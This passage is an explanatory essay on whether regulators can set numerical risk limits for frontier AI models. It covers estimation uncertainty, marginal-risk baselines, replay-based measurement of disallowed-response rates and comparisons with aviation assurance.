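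The case against such limits is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to know whether a model meets them. The probability of a catastrophe through misuse depends on how many people attempt it, how much the model helps them and how often other defences stop them. If each factor could be ten times higher or lower than the best estimate, the estimated probability spans a factor of a million, and a developer can satisfy almost any limit by choosing favourable assumptions. Aviation regulators derived their target from decades of recorded accidents, but there is no such record of catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

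Many developers instead consider marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, which avoids estimating the total. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines. If a developer compared each model only with its predecessor and allowed a 10% increase each time, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

The objection is strongest for catastrophes and much weaker for failures that people can observe and count. OpenAI already uses replays to measure disallowed responses at rates of a few per 100,000, so a developer could set a limit at that level and check whether a model meets it.

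OpenAI's researchers have published a statistical bound for the company's own product. They write that forecasts from replayed conversations can inform a release decision, but they don't propose a rate above which OpenAI would withhold a model. They also computed their bound on new misbehaviour only after the release. EASA asks for generalization bounds on learned components in aircraft, within the limited assurance levels it currently accepts. It is unclear whether any regulator would accept a similar bound as evidence for a general-purpose model. A capability threshold doesn't set a permitted failure rate, so a developer that used such a threshold would first have to agree on a rate with the regulator.
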